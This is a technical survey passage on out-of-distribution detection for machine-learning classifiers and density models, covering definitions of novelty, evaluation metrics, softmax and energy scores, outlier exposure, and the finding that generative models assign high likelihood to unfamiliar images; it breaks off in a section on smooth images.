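# Detecting inputs and situations an AI system has never encountered

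## What counts as an input the system has never encountered

In machine learning, out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that do not come from the same source as the examples a system learned from. Those examples, called the training data, are always limited, so a system in use will sooner or later receive inputs unlike them. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) uses two cases to explain the purpose of a detector. A classifier that learned to name dishes from photographs should reject a selfie, since all its labels are names of dishes. A self-driving car that encounters an object absent from its training footage should warn its driver and hand over control.

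An ordinary classifier divides its probability among the classes it learned and has no option for "none of these". This design makes a closed-world assumption, which is that inputs in use will come from the same distribution as the training data. A distribution is a source of examples, described by how probable each example is. An input from the training distribution is familiar, or in-distribution. An input from a different distribution is novel, or out-of-distribution (OOD). However, "never encountered" has several senses, and an input can be novel in one sense and familiar in another.

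### Why almost every input is new

Nearly every input is new if "never encountered" means that it doesn't exactly match an earlier one. Even two photographs of the same cat taken seconds apart differ in thousands of pixel values, so exact matching is useless as a test. A looser test is whether a new input lies between the old ones. If each image is a point with one coordinate per pixel value, the convex hull of the training points is the smallest region without dents that contains them all. For pins on a flat board, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. An input would count as new if it fell outside the hull.

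This fails too. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) starts from a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball of *d* dimensions. As *d* grows, the chance that a new point falls inside the hull of *N* earlier ones goes to zero unless *N* exceeds roughly 2^(*d*/2)/*d*. At 100 dimensions that is about 11 trillion examples, and even the thumbnail photographs in CIFAR, a common test set, have 3,072 dimensions. This happens because almost all the volume of a high-dimensional shape lies near its surface, as *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) also explains. A 100-dimensional ball shrunk to 95% of its radius keeps only 0.6% of its volume. New points therefore land in the outer shell, where the old ones are too sparse to surround them.

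Real images behave the same way. Balestriero and colleagues measured how many test images fell inside the hull of the training images for handwritten digits, CIFAR and the large photograph collection ImageNet. As they used more of the pixels, the share became negligible long before they had used them all. Replacing pixels with features, the numbers by which a network's inner layers represent an input, helped little. With 30 of the 512 features of a trained network, 14% of the digit images fell inside the hull, none of the CIFAR images and 1% of the ImageNet images. Yet the test images came from the same source as the training images, and networks classify such images well. A detector that flagged every input outside the hull would flag almost everything, including inputs that cause no trouble.

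### Three readings of "new"

So "never encountered" needs a coarser definition. It can mean that an input comes from a different source than the training data, lies outside the region those data cover, or belongs to a kind absent from them. These differences are easy to overlook because an input can be new in all three senses, as the selfie sent to the food classifier is.

A source can change and still produce inputs that look normal individually. Suppose a sensor's training readings scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and a fault then makes every reading fall within 0.01 of zero. Each faulty reading lies where the training data are densest, so only a run of readings would look odd.

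An input can lie outside the region covered by the training data and still belong to a class the system has learned. In an example from *Using Semantic Information for Defining and Detecting OOD Inputs* (2023), the training photographs show birds on trees, but the people who deploy the classifier mean it for birds on trees, water or snow. A photograph of a bird on snow is outside the covered region, but the classifier should still label it "bird". The paper calls the wider set of inputs the classifier is meant to handle the intended distribution. This set can't be determined from the training data, so somebody has to specify it.

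In the opposite case, an input belongs to a class that was absent from training but closely resembles one that was present. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on images of airplanes, cats and trucks and then gave it images of dogs. The network's features for dogs largely overlapped with those for cats, because telling cats from trucks had not required features that separate cats from dogs.

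A covered region can be defined in two ways. One counts an input as new if it lies outside the training distribution's support, meaning that the distribution could never produce it. The other counts an input as new if the probability density there falls below some level. As *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (2022) points out, only the second definition depends on the choice of coordinates. If training lengths are spread evenly from 1 to 100 metres, every length has the same density in metres. If the lengths are recorded as logarithms instead, the density at 100 metres is a hundred times the density at 1 metre, so a cut-off that flagged nothing may now flag the short lengths. A length of 150 metres is outside the support either way. However, a definition based on support often excludes nothing, because a distribution such as a bell curve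 gives every number some density, however small.

*OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark for image classifiers, defines out-of-distribution (OOD) data as data with vanishing density under the training distribution. It treats the label as part of each data point. A car labeled "car" has zero density under the joint distribution of animals and their names, so it is OOD for an animal classifier. This definition makes an unseen kind a special case of an uncovered region, but it also makes novelty depend on the choice of labels.

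In *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, Farquhar and Gal (2022) think ambiguity about what counts as out-of-distribution (OOD) does harm, because researchers may believe they have made progress on OOD data in general when they have done so only in limited cases. They criticise defining OOD data simply as data from a different distribution, and distinguish four types: transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions. Their worry is fair, since much of the field defines novelty by the source of an input and then tests for unseen kinds of input.

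### Kinds of shift and kinds of doubt

Researchers usually distinguish two kinds of distribution shift. A covariate shift changes how inputs look but not their correct labels, as when handwriting is replaced by type, photographs by cartoons, or clean images by noisy ones. In the notation of *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out of Distribution Detection* (Mukhoti, 2023), the distribution of images *p*(*x*) changes while *p*(*y*|*x*), the probability of each label given the image, stays the same. A semantic shift introduces kinds of things absent from training, as when a classifier of cats and dogs receives an image of an airplane and has no correct label to choose.

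Designers want a system to refuse inputs under semantic shift, but under covariate shift they mostly want the right label, so a detector that rejects every cartoon dog hinders them. Yang and colleagues allow exceptions for high-risk work such as medical imaging, where a designer may prefer the system to refuse anything that departs from the training data, including images from a new scanner.

Researchers also distinguish between near and far novelty. For a classifier trained on cats and dogs, a wolf is near and an airplane is far. Near novelty is usually harder to detect. There is no agreed way to measure how near an input is, and inputs can be close in appearance or in meaning. A stuffed toy dog, for example, is close to a real dog only in appearance.

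Uncertainty needs a similar division. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or ambiguity in the data, and more data would not remove it, as with a scrawled digit that could be a 1 or a 7. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data and shrinks as data accumulates, as with a plant species that appears in only three training photographs. Uncertainty due to novelty is epistemic. But a classifier's output most directly expresses label uncertainty, which is doubt about which known class an input belongs to. Li and colleagues argue that this differs from doubt about whether the input comes from the training distribution. The scrawled digit, for example, has high label uncertainty even though it is a familiar kind of input.

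### Neighbouring tasks

Several other research areas study unusual inputs, and their names overlap. In Yang and colleagues' scheme, anomaly detection treats all normal data as a single class and flags any departure from it, whether in appearance (a scratched part on an assembly line) or in kind. Novelty detection in the narrow sense flags only new kinds, and usually treats them as material for further learning rather than as possible faults. Open-set recognition must reject unknown classes and still name the known ones correctly. OOD detection for classifiers has the same two tasks, and Yang and colleagues consider it the same problem as open-set recognition, tested differently. Open-set researchers typically split one dataset by class, for example with six digits known and four unknown, while OOD researchers add a second dataset, such as house numbers for a classifier of animals and vehicles.

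Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, draw these boundaries differently, limiting open-set recognition to new classes within the same domain and letting OOD detection cover any foreign data. Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, report that models trained on images and text together, such as CLIP, have blurred the boundaries further. They say some of these fields have merged or become less active, and the demanding problems that remain are OOD detection and anomaly detection.

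The most important distinction is between a novel input and a wrong answer. A classifier trained on photos can mislabel a photo of a cat and correctly label a cartoon of one. Lu and colleagues therefore list misclassification detection, the search for errors on familiar inputs, as a separate task. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guerin et al., 2022) argues that people who monitor a deployed system should judge the monitor by the wrong predictions it discards, because good OOD results can give a false impression of safety. This argument is reasonable where errors cause financial losses or deaths. But novelty is still worth detecting for its own sake when an input belongs to a class the system has never seen, because every answer the system can give is then wrong.

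### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Nearly all detectors compute a novelty score for each input, a single number that is higher for inputs that seem less familiar, and flag the inputs that score above a threshold. (Many papers use the opposite sign and score familiarity.) A detector can err by flagging a familiar input, called a false alarm, or by failing to flag a novel one, called a miss. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, so an error rate means little without the threshold.

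AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures a detector's performance without requiring a choice of threshold. The curve plots the share of novel inputs that the detector flags against the share of familiar inputs that it flags, as the threshold moves through all its values. The area under it equals the chance that a random novel input scores higher than a random familiar one. If two familiar inputs score 1 and 3 and two novel inputs score 2 and 4, the novel input scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

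FPR@95, short for false positive rate at 95% true positive rate, uses a fixed threshold instead. The threshold is set so that 95% of familiar inputs held back from training pass, and the metric is the share of novel inputs that also pass. Lower is better, and a detector that scored inputs at random would get 95%. The name confuses newcomers because it treats familiar inputs as the "positives", so a false positive is a novel input that the detector missed.

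Neither measure accounts for how rare novel inputs are. Suppose a system receives 1,000,000 inputs, of which 1,000 are novel. Its threshold accepts 95% of familiar inputs, and its FPR@95 is 60%.

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Familiar | 49,950 | 949,050 | 999,000 |
| All | 50,350 | 949,650 | 1,000,000 |

Of 50,350 alarms, only 400 (0.8%) are right, so someone checking them by hand goes through about 126 alarms for each novel input. Novel inputs make up 0.06% of the inputs the detector accepts, down only slightly from 0.1% before filtering. In a laboratory test with 1,000 novel and 1,000 familiar inputs, the same detector would flag 400 novel inputs and 50 familiar ones, so 89% of its alarms would be right. Its AUROC and FPR@95 are the same in both cases.

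In the first case, even if the detector caught all 1,000 novel inputs at the same threshold, just under 2% of its alarms would be right, because the false alarms come from the 999,000 familiar inputs. For this reason, *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis on uncertainty in neural networks, recommends using the area under the precision-recall curve when novel inputs are rare. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, and recall is the share of novel inputs caught. The measure helps only if the test contains novel inputs in roughly their real proportion, which designers rarely know.

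### Where the idea came from

The option of declining to answer is older than modern neural networks. Chow (1957), working on machines that read printed characters, assigned a loss to rejecting a character as well as to misreading it. VisionBib's annotated bibliography *General Character Recognition Issues* credits the paper with introducing rejection into classification. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) sets out an optimum rejection rule and relates the error rate to the rejection rate. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* describes the aim as minimising expected loss. In the simplest case, an error has a loss of 1, a correct answer 0 and a rejection *t*. If the most probable class has probability *p*, the expected loss from answering is 1 − *p*, so the machine should reject whenever 1 − *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* at 0.2, it rejects any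 character whose most probable class has a probability below 80%.

The rule is optimal only if the probabilities are right, and the 1957 paper assumed that the style of the characters and the statistics of the noise were known. That assumption covers a smudge halfway between O and Q, but not a letter from another alphabet.

Bishop (1994), in *Novelty Detection and Neural-Network Validation*, addressed the difficulty of showing that a trained neural network will stay reliable in routine industrial use, and identified novel inputs as an important potential source of errors. The paper gave a quantitative procedure for assessing novelty, related the degree of novelty to the reliability of the network's outputs, and demonstrated the procedure on the monitoring of oil flow in pipelines. Roberts and Tarassenko (1994), in *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection*, modelled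 the "normal" states of a system as a mixture of bell curves and used a novelty boundary around them to detect epileptic seizures in a medical recording.

In 2016, Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed a baseline for deep networks that treats a low probability for the network's top class as a sign that the input is OOD. Yang and colleagues trace OOD detection research back to that baseline and date the first use of the term to 2017. Chow's rule uses the same probability, but Chow's assumptions left out OOD inputs.

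## Low confidence as a sign of unfamiliar input

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, found that the probability a classifier assigns to its top class tends to be lower when the input is unfamiliar and when the answer is wrong. Every classifier already computes this probability, so the method takes little extra computation. Several later scores use the same outputs in other ways.

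### From logits to novelty scores

A classifier's last layer produces one number per class, called a logit. Logits can be positive or negative, and a higher logit means more evidence for its class. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities in two steps. It raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, so that every result is positive, and then divides each result by the sum of them all, so that they add up to 1. If class *k* has logit *z*ₖ, its probability is

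*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

Suppose a classifier of cats, dogs and trucks gives a photograph the logits 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. Logits of 102, 101 and 100 would give the same probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

Two of the four common novelty scores use the class probabilities. The maximum-softmax score is high when the top class has a low probability, and entropy is high when the probability is spread evenly over the classes. The maximum-logit and energy scores use the logits instead. Energy is usually close to the negative of the largest logit, because the largest term dominates the sum of exponentials in its formula.

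The table shows all four scores for two inputs. Input A has logits 10, 9 and 2, which a clear photograph of a catlike dog might produce. Input B has logits 4, 0 and 0, which might come from an object that faintly resembles a cat. A higher score marks the input as more novel.

| Score | Formula | Input A | Input B | Flagged first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 1 − max *p*ₖ | 0.27 | 0.04 | A |
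| Entropy | −Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ | 0.58 | 0.18 | A |
| Maximum logit | −max *z*ₖ | −10 | −4 | B |
| Energy | −log Σ exp(*z*ₖ) | −10.31 | −4.04 | B |

Input A has strong evidence for two classes, so softmax splits the probability between them. Input B has weak evidence for one class but even less for the others, so softmax gives that class 96%.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) proposed the energy score in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* and showed how it relates to the maximum softmax probability, whose logarithm equals the energy plus the largest logit. Familiar inputs tend to have a larger top logit and a lower energy, so these differences partly cancel when the two are added. In one example, a photograph from CIFAR-10 and an unfamiliar image of a house number had top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but their energies, −11.19 and −7.11, were much easier to tell apart.

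For a CIFAR-10 classifier tested on six novel datasets, replacing maximum softmax probability with the energy score reduced the average FPR@95 from 51.0% to 33.0%. The average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and on images of textures it fell from 0.885 to 0.852. The energy score therefore helped much more at the FPR@95 threshold than across all thresholds.

Liu and colleagues also describe energy as theoretically aligned with the probability density of the inputs, but the link is weak for an ordinary classifier. Adding the same amount to all of an input's logits changes its energy but not its probabilities, and the usual training loss depends only on the probabilities. Training tends to lower the energy of familiar inputs because it raises the logit of the correct class, but the loss does not make energy track density.

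### Why softmax has no room for "none of these"

Softmax probabilities add up to 1 for any input, so a classifier of cats and dogs that receives an image of an airplane must give at least one of the two classes a probability of 50% or more. An even split would be the clearest sign of unfamiliar input, but Li and colleagues point out that training gives no reason to expect one. If the airplane has features that separate cats from dogs, the classifier may label it a cat or a dog with high confidence.

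Suppose the network learned to recognise cats by their pointed ears, and the airplane's wings and tail produce a similar response. With logits of 3 for "cat" and −2 for "dog", the probability of "cat" is 99.3%. That is a reasonable probability if the image shows either a cat or a dog, but it doesn't measure whether the image shows either. In a real experiment, Li and colleagues trained a small network to tell automobiles from trucks and then gave it images of dogs. It labelled many of the dogs "truck", with confidence that overlapped entirely with its confidence on real trucks.

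Hendrycks and Gimpel argued that the baseline can work even if confidence is misleading as an absolute number, because a detector only needs familiar inputs to receive higher confidence than novel ones. Their classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%, yet the AUROC for separating noise from digits was 0.90. This ranking was less reliable when novel inputs were close to familiar ones. A network trained on newspaper text to label parts of speech gave words from weblogs an average confidence of 93%, and the AUROC was 0.61.

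The ranking can fail completely far from the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

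Multiplying all of an input's values by a growing factor α moves the input outward along a straight line. There are finitely many regions and each is convex, so the line can't return to a region it has left and must eventually stay in one. From that point each logit changes at a constant rate, the logit with the highest rate increases its lead over the others, and its softmax probability approaches 1. If two logits grow as 2α and α, for example, the top probability is 73% at α = 1 and 99.995% at α = 10. The proof applies to almost every direction and assumes only that no two classes have the same linear formula in a region, which should be true of ordinary trained networks.

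Temperature scaling, a common correction that divides all the logits by a constant, only means that α must be larger to produce the same confidence. Using the maximum logit or energy instead doesn't solve the problem either. If the fastest-growing logit is rising, the input looks more familiar by both scores as α grows.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have a fixed range, so Hein and colleagues tested images experimentally. They multiplied the pixel values of random noise images until a classifier reached 99.9% confidence, which took a median factor of 1.5 for a digit classifier and 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 classifier. When they forced the pixel values back into the valid range, at least 98.7% of the images still received more than 95% confidence from each of four classifiers. They also slightly adjusted noise images to maximize the CIFAR-10 classifier's confidence.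 The AUROC on these was 0.035, meaning they almost always received higher confidence than real photographs.

The failure comes from the architecture. Hein and colleagues proved that radial basis function networks, whose outputs fade with distance from the training examples, give nearly equal probabilities to all classes when an input is far enough away.

### Label uncertainty is not novelty

These results involve noise optimised to fool a classifier, which cameras rarely produce. Li and colleagues raise an objection that applies to ordinary photographs. They argue that scores based on logits measure uncertainty about the label, so they can flag a familiar input whose label is ambiguous and miss a novel input that the classifier labels confidently.

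Familiar inputs can have high label uncertainty. A photograph of a desk with a keyboard, a mouse and a monitor fits several of ImageNet's 1,000 labels, so a good classifier should divide its probability among them. Li and colleagues used human annotations to select ImageNet images that fit more than one label, and compared those images with ImageNet-OOD, whose classes don't overlap with the 1,000. The AUROC for separating the two sets was only about 0.6.

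Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) had already observed, in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, that a classifier with hundreds of similar classes may be unsure about a familiar image because its exact class is hard to determine. They therefore proposed using the maximum logit, which stays high when several classes have strong evidence, as with input A in the table. For a classifier of 365 kinds of scene, it raised the average AUROC from 0.760 to 0.858. With the ten distinct classes of CIFAR-10, it made almost no difference (0.901 to 0.902). It didn't always help on large datasets either. For an ImageNet classifier, AUROC rose from 0.80 to 0.87 on textures but fell from 0.89 to 0.79 on one type of random noise.

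The maximum logit doesn't address the other half of the problem, which is that novel inputs can have low label uncertainty. Li and colleagues found that all the logit-based scores performed close to chance on photographs of striped textures, because ImageNet classifiers were as confident about these as about familiar images. They also tested 14 image models, each trained or adapted to classify ImageNet, on three novel datasets. The average FPR@95, the share of novel images that passed as familiar, was 66.5% for maximum softmax and above 60% for the maximum logit, entropy and energy.

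That average covers a wide range, from 31% for one model on textures to 86% for a small network on ImageNet-OOD. Larger models trained on more data did better. On ImageNet-OOD, the maximum logit had an FPR@95 of 80% with ResNet-50, a standard network trained on ImageNet alone, and 45% with a much larger model first trained on 142 million images. Li and colleagues accept that broad pretraining helps, since a model trained on more kinds of things learns more features to tell them apart. They add that some of the strongest results come from models whose pretraining included the supposedly novel classes.

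Their language test used BART, a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. BART was 96.3% accurate on familiar pairs. On sentence pairs derived from image captions, the FPR@95 was between 95.0% and 95.7% for all four scores, no better than scoring at random. On pairs adapted from questions about Wikipedia, it was between 82.6% and 88.4%, and maximum softmax did better than energy. The caption result is less damaging than it looks because those pairs have the same three labels that BART was trained on. The shift is therefore largely a covariate one, and a designer may well want BART to answer.

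Language models don't always do this badly. *Disentangling Confidence Score Distribution for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection with Energy-Based Learning* (2022) covers the task of recognising what a user wants from a request, where some requests fall outside the supported list. It reports that energy scores separated unsupported requests from supported ones better than softmax scores did. The unsupported requests introduce new kinds of intent, so this test is closer to semantic shift than the caption test is.

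### The case for better scores

One reply to Li and colleagues is that a high logit can reflect familiarity as well as the choice between classes. *Mining In-distribution Attributes in Outliers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) presents the maximum logit as a measure of how strongly an input shows attributes of the familiar data. An airplane should therefore produce weak logits in a cat-dog classifier, because it has few attributes of either animal. But the argument requires every novel input to show these attributes less strongly than every familiar input. The dogs mistaken for trucks are a counterexample, and other novel inputs that resemble familiar data are likely to provide more.

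Researchers also disagree about which logits to use. Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration*, call the maximum logit the simplest and most powerful method, but they reduced its FPR@95 on ImageNet by 6.73% by adding some of the next-highest logits, with the number chosen for each model. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reverses the 2019 ranking and finds that a softmax score with an adjustable temperature generally separates familiar from novel inputs better than the maximum logit. It attributes this to the softmax denominator, which includes every class. Both papers find useful information in the logits below the top one.

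The largest recent gains come from using information the network computes before the logits. *Catalyst* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the energy score by a factor computed from the network's last feature maps, the grids of numbers that record where in an image each feature appears. Networks usually average each grid into a single number before computing logits. To compute its factor, Catalyst also uses each grid's maximum or standard deviation, limits extreme values and adds up the results. It can be combined with ReAct, an earlier method that limits unusually strong features before the logits are computed. The table gives the average FPR@95 in percent, using the best Catalyst variant in each row.

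| Classifier | Maximum softmax | Energy | Catalyst with ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (ResNet-18) | 58.3 | 35.5 | 13.2 |
| CIFAR-100 (ResNet-18) | 79.9 | 70.2 | 34.7 |
| ImageNet (ResNet-50) | 64.8 | 57.5 | 17.0 |

These figures suggest that the 60% average for plain logit scores is a poor guide to what a trained classifier can achieve, but they mostly concern far novelty, such as textures or house numbers. When Hassan and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 classifier on CIFAR-100, whose classes are similar in kind, Catalyst improved only marginally on an earlier method. They think this is probably because the network represents the two sets of images similarly. This fits Li and colleagues' argument that no score can separate inputs to which the network assigns the same features.

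### Training on outliers

If a classifier has no reason to be uncertain about airplanes, a designer can give it one. Outlier exposure adds a second collection of images to training, none of them from the known classes, and trains the network to give every class the same probability on them. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, used this loss for classifiers:

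*L* = average over familiar inputs of [−log *p*(correct class)] + λ × average over outliers of [−(1/*K*) Σ log *p*ₖ]

The first part is the ordinary classification loss. In the second part, *K* is the number of classes, and the term is smallest when all the probabilities are equal. It is 2.51 for the airplane with probabilities of 99.3% and 0.7%, and 0.69 for an even split. The weight λ sets how much the outliers count, and was 0.5 in the image experiments.

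To check that the method worked for more than the outliers used in training, Hendrycks and colleagues tested it on separate datasets, and detection improved there too. With maximum softmax as the score, average AUROC rose from 0.893 to 0.978 for CIFAR-10, from 0.731 to 0.879 for CIFAR-100 and from 0.665 to 0.906 for the 365 kinds of scene. For a classifier of film reviews, it rose from 0.616 to 0.893. A house-number classifier exposed to photographs of natural scenes became better at detecting emojis and street-sign letters, which look nothing like those photographs.

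Variety among the outliers matters more than their number. The CIFAR-10 classifier had an average area under the precision-recall curve of 78.5% with outliers from ten CIFAR-100 classes, 85.1% with 30 classes, and only 85.3% with 50. Familiar images with added noise made poor outliers because the network memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting other novel inputs.

Hein and colleagues had more success with noise that they adjusted during training to maximize the network's confidence, but the benefit was uneven. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, AUROC rose from 0.850 to 0.981 on house numbers but barely changed on CIFAR-100, going from 0.856 to 0.852. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) reports that real photographs also help little when the familiar data are very diverse or the anomalies are subtle, and that random natural images were not very informative for finding defects in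 manufactured parts.

Designers can also apply outlier exposure to energy. Liu and colleagues penalised familiar images whose energy rose above one bound and outliers whose energy fell below another. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the average FPR@95 to 3.3%, compared with 8.5% for the softmax version.

Outlier exposure may also make a network less accurate. Li and colleagues trained two networks on CIFAR-10, one normally and one with outlier exposure, and tested both on covariate shifts, including images of the same classes from other collections and images with blur, fog or other corruptions. Outlier exposure reduced accuracy by more than 10% on these tests. It also reduced accuracy on familiar images and didn't improve the detection of handwritten digits as unfamiliar. Their explanation is that training a network to be uncertain about a broad range of images also makes it uncertain about unusual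 images of known classes, which it should still label correctly.

Hendrycks and colleagues chose λ so that it barely affected classification accuracy, and in most experiments they added outliers only in a short final stage of training. Li and colleagues used the same λ of 0.5 but included outliers throughout 100 passes over the data. The size of the drop in accuracy may therefore depend on the training procedure, and a comparison with one architecture and one outlier collection can't show how general the drop is. But a designer who tests only on familiar images could miss the drop under covariate shift.

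### Adding a "none of these" class

Outlier exposure keeps the original classes and trains the classifier to spread probability evenly across them for outliers. A more direct change is to add a class for everything else. A cat-dog classifier would then have a third logit, trained on images of other things, and softmax could give an airplane a high probability of being neither.

Li and colleagues call adding an extra class for unknown inputs the most natural way to fix a classifier that has no such option. In their test, its success depended heavily on the examples in that class. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "none of these", and then showed it the remaining CIFAR-100 classes. It identified bottles and cans, which resemble cups, as unknown. It did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups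 or skyscrapers.

Two classes represent very little of everything else, so the experiment illustrates the weakness but doesn't measure how a broad extra class would perform. Hendrycks and colleagues tried a reject class with their much larger outlier collections and found it less competitive than an ordinary classifier trained to divide its probability evenly. Li and colleagues think the extra class can work when the novel inputs have something in common and the designer can collect representative examples. They doubt this is possible in autonomous driving, where the unfamiliar objects are different each time.

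## Low probability density as a sign of unfamiliar input

A classifier learns what separates its classes, which may be little help in judging whether an input belongs to any of them. A density model instead estimates the probability density *p*(*x*) of any input *x* under the training distribution, and a detector flags inputs for which *p*(*x*) is low. The method needs no labels, and it seems to address novelty directly, because a classifier has had few examples to learn from in a region of low density. Bishop proposed the idea in 1994.

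*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) showed that neural density models gave some novel images higher densities than familiar ones. Researchers had expected the models to detect unfamiliar images because they could by then generate realistic ones.

### How a network gives an image a density

Most of their experiments used Glow, which is a normalizing flow. A flow turns an image *x* into a list of numbers *z* = *f*(*x*) of the same length, using steps that it can reverse exactly. Training adjusts *f* so that the *z* values of the training images follow a standard bell curve in every coordinate. The density of an image then comes from the change-of-variables formula:

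log *p*(*x*) = log *p*_z(*f*(*x*)) + log |det ∂*f*/∂*x*|

The first term is high when *z* is near the centre of the bell curve. The second, the volume term, measures how much *f* stretches the space around *x*. In one dimension, if *f* doubles all distances near *x*, the density at *x* is twice the density at *z*, because the same probability occupies half the length near *x* that it does near *z*.

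Training maximizes the average log-likelihood, log *p*(*x*), over the training images. The total probability is always 1, so raising the density in one region lowers it elsewhere. Unfamiliar images therefore seemed likely to have low densities.

Researchers usually report bits per dimension, which is −log₂ *p*(*x*) divided by the number of pixel values in the image. Fewer bits mean a higher density. A model that assigned equal probability to all 256 brightness levels would need 8 bits per value.

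### The house-number result

Nalisnick and colleagues trained one Glow model on CIFAR-10, a set of animal and vehicle photographs, and another on FashionMNIST, a set of small grey images of clothing. They then used each model to compute densities for test images from its own dataset and for images from a different dataset.

| Training data | Familiar test images (bits per dimension) | Novel images (bits per dimension) |
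|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the difference of 1.075 bits per dimension adds up to about 3,300 bits, which corresponds to a density roughly 10^994 times higher for the house numbers. For the clothing model, the difference is about 880 bits over 784 pixels. The whole distribution of house-number scores lay at higher densities, so a few extreme images didn't cause these averages.

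A detector that flags low densities therefore does much worse than guessing. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) reports a later test of flows, in which the AUROC for house numbers against CIFAR-10 was 0.063, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

The failure is asymmetric, since a Glow model trained on house numbers does give CIFAR-10 images lower densities. Kamkari and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.987 for that pairing. Nalisnick and colleagues also found that a model trained on celebrity faces gave house numbers higher densities than faces, and that a model trained on ImageNet gave much higher densities to house numbers, and slightly higher densities to CIFAR images, than to ImageNet images.

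To check whether the problem was specific to Glow, they then tried PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from the ones before it, and a variational autoencoder (VAE), which represents an image by a short code and estimates its density from that. Both had the same problem. Within Glow, the first term of the formula was slightly lower for house numbers, as it should be, but the volume term was much higher. The researchers therefore trained a constant-volume Glow, in which the volume term is the same for every image, but house numbers still had the higher density. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained models changed almost nothing. Stopping training early would not have helped either, since house numbers had the higher density throughout training.

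### High density outside the typical set

One explanation is that a point can have high density even though the distribution almost never produces anything near it. For example, in a standard bell curve with 3,072 dimensions, the square of each coordinate averages 1, so a sample's squared distance from the centre is close to 3,072 and its distance is close to 55. Nearly all samples lie between 53 and 58 from the centre. Yet the density is highest at the centre, where it is about 10^667 times the density at a typical sample's distance.

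Samples rarely fall near the centre because it contains so little volume. The volume of a thin shell at distance *r* grows as *r*^3071, and this growth outweighs the falling density until *r* reaches about 55. The log density at the centre is 0.72 bits per dimension higher than at a usual sample, which is comparable to the 1.075-bit advantage Glow gives house numbers. So differences of this size can occur without any error in the density.

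The region that contains nearly all the samples is the typical set. For a single input, the definition is that −log *p*(*x*) lies within a small margin ε of its average value, the entropy *H*:

|−log *p*(*x*) − *H*| ≤ ε

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), by four of the five researchers behind the 2018 result, proposed flagging inputs outside this set, including those with unusually high density. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) generalized the test and found that it worked well in the settings where plain likelihood had failed. It concluded that those failures are not clear evidence of a badly fitted model.

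Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, object that the choice of the typical set is arbitrary. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but the typical set consists of sequences with about 75 heads. Replacing one sequence that has 75 heads with the all-heads sequence keeps the set the same size and raises its total probability, because the all-heads sequence is about 850 billion times as probable as the one it replaces. Small size and high total probability therefore can't be the reason to prefer the typical set.

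This objection is sound, though most people who saw 100 heads would still suspect a different coin, because a two-headed coin is an obvious alternative. The definition of a typical set doesn't include any alternatives.

Zhang and colleagues also point out that the explanation requires house numbers to lie within the support of the CIFAR-10 distribution. They find this implausible because they would not expect CIFAR-10's source to produce a house number even after infinitely many draws. They admit that nobody can test this assumption.

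### Smooth images and low-dimensional data

A second explanation is that smooth images are easy to model, whatever they show. Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar values, so a network can predict much of an image from local patterns alone and needs few bits to encode a smooth one. In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) found that flows learn these local pixel correlations, along with general transformations that are not specific to the training data.

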